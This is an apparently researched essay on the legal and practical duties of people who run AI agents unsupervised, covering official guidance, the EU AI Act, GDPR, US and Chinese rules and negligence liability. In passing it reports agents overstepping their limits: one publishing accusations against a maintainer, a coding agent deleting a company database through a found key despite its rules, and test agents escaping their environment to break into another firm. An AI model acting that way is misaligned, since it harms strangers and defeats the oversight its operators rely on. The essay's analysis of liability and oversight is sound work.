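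When Stability Solutions built its first agent for outsiders to talk to, it also had employees vet the outsiders' messages before the agent received them. A hobbyist working alone could do this for an hour or two in the evening, but not for much longer.

### How long is too long, and how often to review

None of these texts gives a maximum length for an unsupervised run. This is reasonable because the right limit depends on what the agent can do, but officials could have offered a few examples or a method for choosing a limit.

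Dayos gives a concrete review interval, which is rare. Each action in its lowest-risk group produces a record, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records "biweekly". The word can mean twice a week or every two weeks, so a bad action might wait up to about four days or up to fourteen. Either delay may be acceptable for password resets, because the person who asked for help confirms each fix and the company can reverse it, but neither would be acceptable for accusations against a stranger.

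A private operator can work out a rough limit from how much they could put right afterwards. If the agent takes *a* actions an hour that affect other people, and the operator could correct at most *n* of them in an evening, it shouldn't run unsupervised for more than *n*/*a* hours. Take an operator who could explain and withdraw six actions:

- An agent that submits one code fix every two hours can run for 12 hours, which covers a night.
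- An agent that sends ten emails an hour reaches the limit after 36 minutes.
- For an action that nobody can correct, such as cancelling a stranger's booking in a full gym class, *n* is zero, so the agent shouldn't take it unsupervised at all.

The rule wrongly treats all correctable actions as equally harmful, and people will overestimate how much they can repair in an evening. It still gives an operator something specific to write down before starting the agent, unlike the phrase "extended periods".

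### What the texts leave out about strangers

Cyber-security agencies focus mostly on attackers, systems and data, so they offer little to bystanders. The six agencies ask organisations to assign responsibility for errors and adverse outcomes, but they don't explain how an outsider would find the person responsible.

IMDA goes somewhat further, warning that agents can overwhelm outside systems with requests and treating emails to outsiders as hard to reverse. It also recommends telling users when they are dealing with an agent and giving them a human contact in case it malfunctions. But by users it means people who use an agent at work or deal with an organisation through one. Shambaugh wasn't a user of MJ Rathbun, and the customer who lost a place in the gym class had no dealings with Andrew's agent. A private operator has to extend this advice to anyone the agent might affect, by putting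 the contact address on the agent's public accounts.

The rules on approval need a similar extension. The OpenClaw case study lists sending external communications "on behalf of the organisation" among the actions that need human review. For a private person, who has no organisation, the sensible reading is that the rule covers any message to somebody who hasn't agreed to hear from the agent.

Even with these extensions, the texts don't cover how quickly an operator should answer a complaint, whether to correct what the agent has published, or whether to read a website's rules before the agent visits it. Wikipedia's bot policy is more useful on all three, although it sets no deadline in hours. Volunteers wrote it for people who run automated accounts among strangers, and a hobbyist's position is much closer to theirs than to a government department's. A private operator can also easily adapt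 the American practice of coordinating with affected parties, by sending them a message the same day.

### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

One argument for leaving guidance voluntary is that it can affect even operators who never read it. IDMWORKS, a digital identity consultancy, repeats a legal analysis that voluntary NIST guidance "becomes the standard of reasonable care". If courts come to judge carelessness partly by official advice, not knowing the advice won't be much of a defense. Legislators would also not have to write detailed rules for software that changes quickly.

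The argument works better for companies than for hobbyists. A company has lawyers who follow such developments, and is easy to find and sue. A hobbyist who has never heard of the guidance can't adjust to it in advance, and the person harmed may never learn whom to sue. The two most detailed texts address organisations, so a private operator can plausibly reply that officials wrote them for someone else. A judge would also find "extended periods" as hard to interpret as an operator does.

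The lists for individuals are harder to dismiss on those grounds, so their gaps are more serious. An operator who kept no log and never checked on the agent could point out that CSA asked only organisations to log and monitor. CSA surely didn't mean to excuse anyone, but people may treat a short list as complete.

The opposing view is that hobbyists don't read official guidance at all. Imoh writes from experience in *OpenClaw Security* that users who run into serious trouble aren't careless, but that they installed the program, assumed the defaults were safe and never went back to set limits. The Chinese college notice cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet by February 2026. That count is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes companies as well as hobbyists. It also predates the Chinese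 and Singaporean advice, so it shows how people behave without guidance and can't show that they ignored it.

The sceptics are probably right about the typical hobbyist, but their own evidence also suggests that people who never read guidance keep the default settings. Officials can therefore reach them through the developers and hosts who choose those settings. The six agencies already ask developers for fail-safe defaults, and the Chinese guidelines address cloud companies. Some hosts also pass on warnings to their customers. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* explains how attackers could take over a badly configured server.

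That warning is meant to protect the customer, but a host could use the same page to ask for an end date and a contact address. OpenClaw's installer could include the same questions, and its half-hourly check could expire after a few days unless a person renewed it. Skilled users could change that default in a minute, so it would hardly inconvenience them. It wouldn't restrain an operator who deliberately removes safeguards, but it would help those who never thought about when the agent should stop.

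Better defaults will take time to reach existing installations, and some people look for advice before they start. For them, CSA could add a seventh item to its list, advising individuals to set an end date and put a contact address on the agent's accounts.

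## Which AI laws reach the operator

Official guidance is voluntary, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, is binding and covers agents. Its strictest duties fall on businesses that use AI for a short list of sensitive purposes, so a private person running an agent as a hobby has almost no duties under it. That person often has more duties under data protection law.

The amendments also postponed several of the Act's deadlines. These are the dates that matter to an operator, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

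| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the duties to disclose AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Newly added bans, and the marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
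| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

### Deployer, provider or both

The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that reads a bug report and submits a fix clearly meets this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", although the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

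A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, and that it doesn't necessarily require technical control. An operator who lets the agent make all the decisions still has this authority. MJ Rathbun's operator had it despite sending the agent only a few words at a time.

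Operators outside the EU can also be deployers if people use the agent's output in the EU. The guidelines limit this to output that the deployer expects to reach the EU, such as deep fakes posted on the open internet. An American whose agent writes a public blog may therefore be covered, but probably not one whose agent writes a private report that someone unexpectedly forwards to the EU.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so one person can be both provider and deployer. Someone who signs up for a finished agent is only a deployer. OpenClaw is harder to classify because it doesn't work without a model, and the operator chooses the model, the tools and the character file.

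The guidelines exempt developers of free, open-source components from the transparency duties if the components don't amount to an AI system by themselves. If OpenClaw is a component, the operator who connects it to a model may be the finished agent's only provider. If it is already a system, its developers may be the provider, at least if they supply it as part of a commercial activity. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds a similar problem when a deployer takes an open-weight model, adds a program that runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The paper argues that the Act doesn't make clear who is liable for what the combination does.

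Installing OpenClaw in the ordinary way seems closer to using a product than to developing one, because the operator mostly picks from options the developers supply. But the guidelines' example of a user is someone who needs no "modifications or additional components", and operators nearly always add components.

### The exemption for personal use

Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity", but only from the obligations of deployers, so a hobbyist who is also a provider still has a provider's obligations. The European Commission counts an activity as professional if it brings a regular economic benefit or is part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. Someone who runs a bug-fixing agent out of curiosity is therefore exempt from the deployer obligations, but a programmer who receives monthly sponsorship for the same work is not.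 It is less clear whether the exemption covers someone whose agent builds up their portfolio for a job search.

Publishing doesn't end the exemption. The guidelines' examples of personal use include deep fakes that individuals share on social media. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines had denied the exemption to public deep fakes that could affect matters of public interest, but the final list of examples contains no such limit. An operator's activity could therefore count as purely personal even if their agent publishes accusations about a stranger publicly online. This is strange, since the case for not regulating private life is strongest when its effects stay private.

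The Act's other exemptions would help less. The open-source exemption doesn't cover systems subject to the transparency rules. The research exemption covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the exemption for testing before release excludes tests in real-world conditions. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment, but ran a general-purpose framework on other people's real projects.

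### High-risk uses and the deployer's duties

An AI system is high-risk if it needs outside assessment and is either one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples. A system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision, is exempt unless it profiles people.

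Only a high-risk system brings the duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately
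- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

These duties would have been useful in the MJ Rathbun case, where the operator did not suspend the agent promptly and, it seems, did not keep its logs. But Annex III does not list submitting code or writing a blog.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to ignore or override the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A chat command that works only when the user types one exact word would be hard to defend under this rule, and so would a stop that leaves sub-agents running.

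Article 14 doesn't specify how often a person must check the system. If an agent screens job applications at three in the morning, it is in use then, so arguably somebody must be able to oversee it at that hour. Review the next day still seems to count as effective oversight if the agent only ranks the applications and a person reads them before anything happens, but not if the agent sends rejection letters overnight.

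### What an agent has to disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission names coding agents and social media bots as examples of such systems. According to the Commission's guidelines, agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider can't predict when an agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

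This disclosure duty comes closer than any other part of the Act to helping Shambaugh find out whose agent had attacked him, but it is a weak solution. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The part about the person behind the agent comes from Commission guidelines, which courts need not follow. A name also doesn't provide a way to contact that person. Because the duty falls on the provider, a hobbyist who deletes the disclosure from the agent's instructions may break no rule in the Act, unless the change makes the hobbyist a provider.

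Deployers have a separate duty to label deep fakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Similarly, a provider need not make the system say it is an AI in a reply that a person has properly reviewed and sent. Holding an agent's drafts until someone can review them in the morning therefore reduces the operator's legal duties as well as the risk of harm.

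### Three operators

Suppose a hobbyist in the EU runs an agent that submits bug fixes to open-source projects and blogs about them, and earns nothing from it. The personal exemption removes the hobbyist's duties as a deployer, so the Act doesn't require them to watch the agent, keep a log or suspend it after a complaint. If the hobbyist also counts as the provider, the agent must identify itself as an AI to the maintainers it writes to.

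A freelancer sells handmade furniture designs, and her agent answers customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds. This is professional use, so she is a deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the laws they trigger. For customer service, it lists the AI Act's transparency rules and data protection law, and it treats such an agent as high-risk only if it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. If the freelancer bought a finished service, its seller has to make sure the agent tells customers they are dealing with an AI. If she assembled the agent herself and runs it under her business name, that duty is probably hers. The Act doesn't require her to check the refunds.

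She also has a mild duty concerning AI literacy, the skills to use AI sensibly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires businesses to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level. A freelancer working alone has little to do to meet this duty.

The third operator is a **firm of ten people** whose agent reads CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections. This use is high-risk, and *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example. From 2 December 2027, the firm will need a trained person with the authority to intervene and will have to keep logs for six months. OpenClaw's default log folder is temporary, so it won't meet the logging requirement.

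The firm could also take on the provider's much heavier duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and a formal compliance assessment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this happens if the firm gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose agent that wasn't high-risk. The original provider must then help with documentation, known limitations and technical access. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the original provider owes no help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A ten-person firm could therefore have all the duties and no help because of one sentence in a framework's documentation. It would do better to buy a product made for recruitment or read the CVs itself.

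| | Hobbyist | Freelancer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's duties under the Act | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk use | No | Not for ordinary customer service | Yes |
| Duties now | Disclosure, if also the provider | Literacy; labelling of some public text; disclosure, if also the provider | The same as the freelancer |
| Added in December 2027 | None | None | Oversight, monitoring, suspension, logs and notice to candidates |

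### Agents without a fixed purpose

These answers depend on each agent doing only its assigned job. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. That works for a program that only sorts CVs, but the freelancer's agent has a mailbox and a memory. If a job application arrived among the customer complaints, the agent might compare it with earlier applications and recommend a candidate. It would then be doing recruitment work that neither the provider nor the freelancer had intended.

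Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly relies on systems having clear boundaries when they go into use, fairly stable risks, and a clear division of responsibility among the people involved. Agents strain all three assumptions. Their opening example is Anthropic's experiment in letting Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Annex III doesn't list selling snacks, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to such an agent however erratic it became.

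Even if the requirements for high-risk systems did apply, they wouldn't always fit agents. High-risk systems must be accurate, and Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy requires a standard of correctness. Testers can score an image classifier against labelled pictures, but they have no set of correct answers for a task like "improve open-source software". Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* lists this among the questions that technical standards still have to settle.

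The Commission's draft guidelines try to clarify how to determine a system's intended purpose. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as intended too. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the uses it forbids. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity, and it closes an obvious loophole.

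Read literally, however, it would make a general-purpose agent high-risk even for a freelancer who only uses the agent to file invoices, and she would have to keep its logs for six months. The provider could avoid this by excluding recruitment, credit and the other high-risk uses in all its documents, without changing what the agent can do. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

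Others find the Act's basic design sound. Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left agents undefined so that the rules would survive changes in technology. The law firm Bristows makes the same argument in *Spotlight on Agentic AI*. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on where it works, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. They therefore say a provider should start by listing the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They criticize the lack of official guidance but think the existing framework covers the risks in principle.

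They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently comply with the Act. Critics could cite this as proof that the Act doesn't suit agents. Defenders can reply that a safety law need not allow every product, and that reply is convincing for a recruitment agent.

The defenders are right that the Act needs no new definition to cover agents, but adding one would have changed nothing for a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator. A narrower personal exemption, one that ends when an agent acts on strangers in public, would change the legal position of such operators. It would also give many harmless hobbyists legal duties, but European data protection law has drawn a similar line for more than twenty years.

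### Data protection law and the household exemption

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place. The GDPR covers the handling of information about identifiable people and, like the AI Act, has an exemption for "purely personal or household" activity. An agent that sorts its operator's own letters and family photographs normally falls under this exemption.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish church had put up web pages about her colleagues in the parish, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. She made no money from the pages and apparently meant no harm. The Court held that the exemption, then in an older directive with almost the same wording, didn't cover publication to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), it also refused the exemption to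 a homeowner whose security camera filmed part of the street.

A hobbyist whose agent researches a maintainer and publishes an essay about them is in much the same position as the church volunteer. The AI Act may exempt this operator, but under the GDPR they are probably a controller, the person who decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for using the data, must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and normally has a month to answer a request to correct or erase it. A month is far too slow for the translator whose clients are receiving accusations, but the GDPR does give her a legal claim against the operator that the AI Act doesn't.

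The operator might reply that the essay was journalism, for which EU countries must make exceptions. In *Buivids* (2019) the Court accepted that a private person's YouTube video could count as journalism. It is much less clear that an article can have a journalistic purpose if the operator neither asked for it nor read it. Location may be a better defence, because the GDPR generally covers operators based in the EU, but covers those elsewhere only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

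The freelancer has no exemption, because she handles customers' messages for her business. She needs data-processing contracts with the host and the model supplier if they handle the messages for her. If the agent emails her customer list to the wrong person, she generally has to tell the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If nobody is watching the agent, she could find out a weekend late and report it late as a result. She can't rely on that delay, because the GDPR also requires appropriate security, and a set-up in which nobody could notice a leak would count against her.

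The recruitment firm has the most to do, and it can't wait until December 2027 because Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Adding a manager who clicks "approve" may not avoid this restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. The manager's approval would therefore be a poor defence if the manager accepted the agent's rankings as readily as Claude Code users accept its requests.

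The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amending it alongside the AI Act, but the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. General laws still apply, such as those against hacking and deceptive business practices. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

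The best-known state laws, California's and New York's on frontier models, place duties on the large companies that develop the models. A few others apply to operators. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. This law can apply to a private person, but it doesn't cover an agent that insults a programmer without trying to do either of those things. Laws in Utah and Maine could affect a freelancer who runs an agent. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they use generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and Maine requires a notice if a chatbot used in trade could pass for a human.

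More rules apply to AI used in hiring. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and may not use it in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. California also bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy, though this rule applies only once someone sues.

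China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they mostly leave out a person who runs an agent for their own use. But since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required users who publish AI-generated content on online platforms to declare it and use the platform's label. A hobbyist whose agent blogs on a Chinese platform therefore has a duty that the EU's personal exemption would remove. The industry ministry's "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw are only advice.

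### Run time and supervision

As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no law that sets a maximum run time for a privately run agent or requires a person to supervise one while it runs. The search covered EU law much more thoroughly than American state law or Chinese regulations, and barely covered other countries, so a local or very recent rule may exist. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly on liability for autonomous agents' actions by mid-2026.

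The EU's oversight rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring supervision, but they don't start until December 2027, don't limit how long an agent can run unchecked, and don't apply to hobbyists. The missing time limit is defensible, since the right length depends on what the agent can do, but the lack of a duty to respond to harm is harder to defend. Under the AI Act, a hobbyist in the EU can leave an agent running for a month without checking it, and doesn't have to switch it off even after learning that it has harmed someone.

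## When the operator is liable for harm

The AI Act may let a hobbyist leave a harmful agent running, but people harmed by the agent can still sue the hobbyist. They can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person and owns nothing a court could take. They have to rely on ordinary law, mainly tort, which covers wrongful harm outside a contract.

Courts have barely begun to apply that law to agents. As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no judgment on whether a private operator must pay for harm caused by an unattended agent. The best guides are older cases about barges, manholes and newspapers. The rules below are mainly American and English, and vary between countries and US states.

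### What a victim has to prove

The most likely claim is negligence, which rests on four premises. If one fails, so does the claim.

- **Duty:** the operator had to take reasonable care not to harm the victim.
- **Breach:** the operator took less care than a reasonable person would have.
- **Causation:** the harm wouldn't have happened without the breach and isn't too remote from it.
- **Damage:** the victim suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

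Suppose a hobbyist shares a rented server with a small online shop and leaves an agent to clear out old files. While the hobbyist sleeps, the agent deletes the shop's order records, which costs the shop $20,000 in lost sales and recovery work. The hobbyist didn't order the deletion and never imagined it would happen.

Duty is fairly easy to establish here. California holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, according to the state Legislature's analysis of a recent AI bill. Other places have similar rules, but courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. If the agent had instead overloaded a payment service, a business that lost sales as a result might get nothing. Courts also differ on whether deleted records count as damaged property.

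To deny breach, the hobbyist will say that nobody could have predicted the deletion. That usually isn't enough, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with lit paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was burned in an explosion that nobody had expected. The Post Office was still liable, because burns from the lamps were foreseeable.

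By late 2026, deleting data is a well-known way for agents to fail. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds in April 2026. The agent's instructions included explicit safety rules, but it found a key in an unrelated file that let it delete the data. An operator who gives an agent the power to delete a stranger's records can hardly claim that the deletion was unforeseeable.

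Causation is often the operator's best defence, because the victim has to show that a missing precaution would have made a difference. A 24-hour limit, for example, would have come too late to prevent MJ Rathbun's article, though the lack of one may have caused some of the later harm. If the shop's records were beyond recovery by 3 a.m., proving that the hobbyist skipped a 9 a.m. review doesn't help the shop. Its better argument is that the agent never needed access to those files. If an attacker tricked the agent into deleting them, the hobbyist can try to blame the attacker, but that defence is weak if careful operators guard against that kind of attack.

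The need to prove damage rules out many complaints about agents. The gym customer who lost a place in a class and a maintainer who wastes an evening on worthless code have both been wronged, but a court would probably award them little or nothing.

The shop also has to prove all this largely from the hobbyist's own records. A court can order the hobbyist to hand over the logs, and in many places it can assume they contained damaging evidence if somebody deletes them once a lawsuit is likely. An operator who wipes the server after a complaint may end up worse off than one whose log contains embarrassing details. A written plan for the run is good evidence of care if the operator followed it, but very damaging to their case if they didn't.

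### What a precaution is worth

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from a case about an unattended barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the barge broke loose in New York harbour, a tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. The employee who looked after the barge had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours and had to bear part of the loss. He left open whether the barge also needed somebody aboard at night.

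Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce the probability, say from *P*₀ to *P*₁, so the more useful version is *B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

If nobody checks the agent, the shop's $20,000 loss has, say, a 0.1% chance of happening each day. A daily check takes $5 worth of the hobbyist's time and lowers the chance to 0.05%. It prevents 0.0005 × $20,000 = $10 of expected harm, which is more than the $5 it costs, so omitting it is careless. The figures here and in the next table are invented. The table assumes that the hobbyist already makes this check and is considering one more precaution.

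| Additional precaution | Cost per day | Daily risk falls from 0.05% to | Expected harm prevented per day | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second check in the evening | $5 | 0.04% | $2 | No |
| Getting up at 3 a.m. to check | $40 | 0.03% | $4 | No |
| Holding all deletions until morning | $1 | 0.01% | $8 | Yes |

The hobbyist may therefore sleep through the night, but only because an easier precaution, restricting what the agent can delete, does more good than getting up to check on it. An operator who argues that constant supervision would be unreasonable still hasn't explained why the agent could delete things unsupervised.

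A working stop reduces *L* rather than *P*. At a daily risk of 0.1%, a stop that would limit the loss to $4,000 lowers the expected harm from $20 to $4 a day. Testing it for an evening, at a cost of perhaps $60, pays for itself in four days.

The burden of setting an end date is whatever the operator gives up by stopping the agent. That may be a lot in the middle of an experiment, but close to nothing once the operator has the answer or has lost interest. The expected harm continues every day the agent runs, so an operator who forgets about an agent and leaves it running easily fails Hand's test.

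A complaint raises the expected harm. If an agent has just harmed somebody, the chance that it will do so again tomorrow might be 5% instead of 0.1%. The expected harm is then $1,000 a day, far more than the operator would lose by pausing a hobby project. Leaving an agent on after a credible complaint is probably the clearest breach an operator can commit, even if the original act was unforeseeable.

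Nobody really knows these probabilities, and judges rarely do the arithmetic. A jury usually decides what a reasonable person would have done, perhaps with official guidance as evidence. The formula is still useful to an operator before a run, because people tend to count only their own losses and the formula includes a stranger's loss in full.

Following common practice is only a partial defence. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, observes that thousands of people have set up OpenClaw bots in much the same way, with what society has treated, at least by omission, as reasonable care. But a similar argument failed in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible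 precaution.

### Blaming the agent

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 2026, bars operators from arguing in their defence that the agent acted on its own. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". "Used" covers a private person running one agent. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is broad enough to include such an agent, as it closely resembles the one in the EU AI Act.

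Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes AB 316 as "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate than "a simple but powerful guardrail", the description in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law doesn't make anyone liable, so the shop still has to prove all four premises. The hobbyist can no longer use the defence that the agent decided to do it, but can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. A competent lawyer will therefore recast the barred defence as an argument that no reasonable person would have expected the harm.

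The hobbyist can also argue that another person or entity was at fault. If a court found the hobbyist 70% at fault and the developer of a defective add-on 30%, the hobbyist's share of the $20,000 would be $14,000. The court couldn't assign a share to the agent, because the agent is neither a person nor a legal entity.

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Brinsa, Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies had claimed they lost control of a system, records later showed that it had done what somebody told it to do. Ferguson's words were "audit trails tell the real story", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

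These remarks aren't law, as Brinsa stresses, and they set no precedent. They are also narrower than they seem. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that a company isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that he told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency should rely on its existing powers. Those powers mainly cover unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. They could apply to a freelancer whose agent misleads customers, but probably not to a hobbyist who sells nothing. Victims can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

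Ferguson's point about records is persuasive where the agent had a specific instruction, but less so where it had an open-ended goal. A complete log of an agent told to "improve open-source software" might contain no instruction for or against attacking a maintainer. The fault then lies in how the operator set up the agent, and the victim still has to prove breach.

#### The debate after July 2026

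In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI agents the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was liable when no human had told the agent to hack the company.

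Much of the uncertainty comes from laws that depend on intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, because the main federal one applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. If Andrew's gym had been in the United States, a prosecutor would have had trouble showing that Andrew meant to interfere with somebody else's booking, because he had only asked whether it was possible. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it would have failed because the loss was tiny. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted from a Bloomberg report in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

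Stanciuc also describes two proposals in Congress. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The other, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Neither is aimed at hobbyists, but either might let someone harmed by a hobbyist's agent sue the model's developer, a richer defendant.

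### Whether an agent is like an employee

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. If courts treated an AI agent as an employee, its operator would be liable for whatever it did while pursuing its task. The operator might escape liability for acts unrelated to the task, but MJ Rathbun's article probably wouldn't have counted as unrelated, because the agent was supposed to blog about its work.

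American agency law doesn't currently count software as an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely cited summary of that law, defines agency as a consensual relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under their control. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

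Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly to software. The law manages human agents through incentives and penalties. For software, they would rather use it as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Much of this prevention can happen in the interfaces between programs, where a service can refuse requests outside the agent's permissions. The PocketOS case supports this approach, because the key allowed a deletion that the written rules forbade.

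Treating the agent as a tool is more lenient on a careful operator than treating it as an employee, although it sounds tougher. A victim generally has to prove that the user of a tool was at fault, but doesn't have to prove that an employer was personally at fault for harm done by an employee.

Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. An operator who gives an agent a payment card should therefore expect to pay for what the agent orders, at least if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

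The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed the passenger, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. This small-claims decision binds no other court, and it concerned a business talking to its own customer, but it suggests that an operator who tries to avoid liability by blaming an agent may also fail.

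### Defamation and the operator who never looked

The freelance translator falsely accused of selling machine translations would probably sue for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, federal law usually shields the discussion site from such a claim, so she would have to sue the operator.

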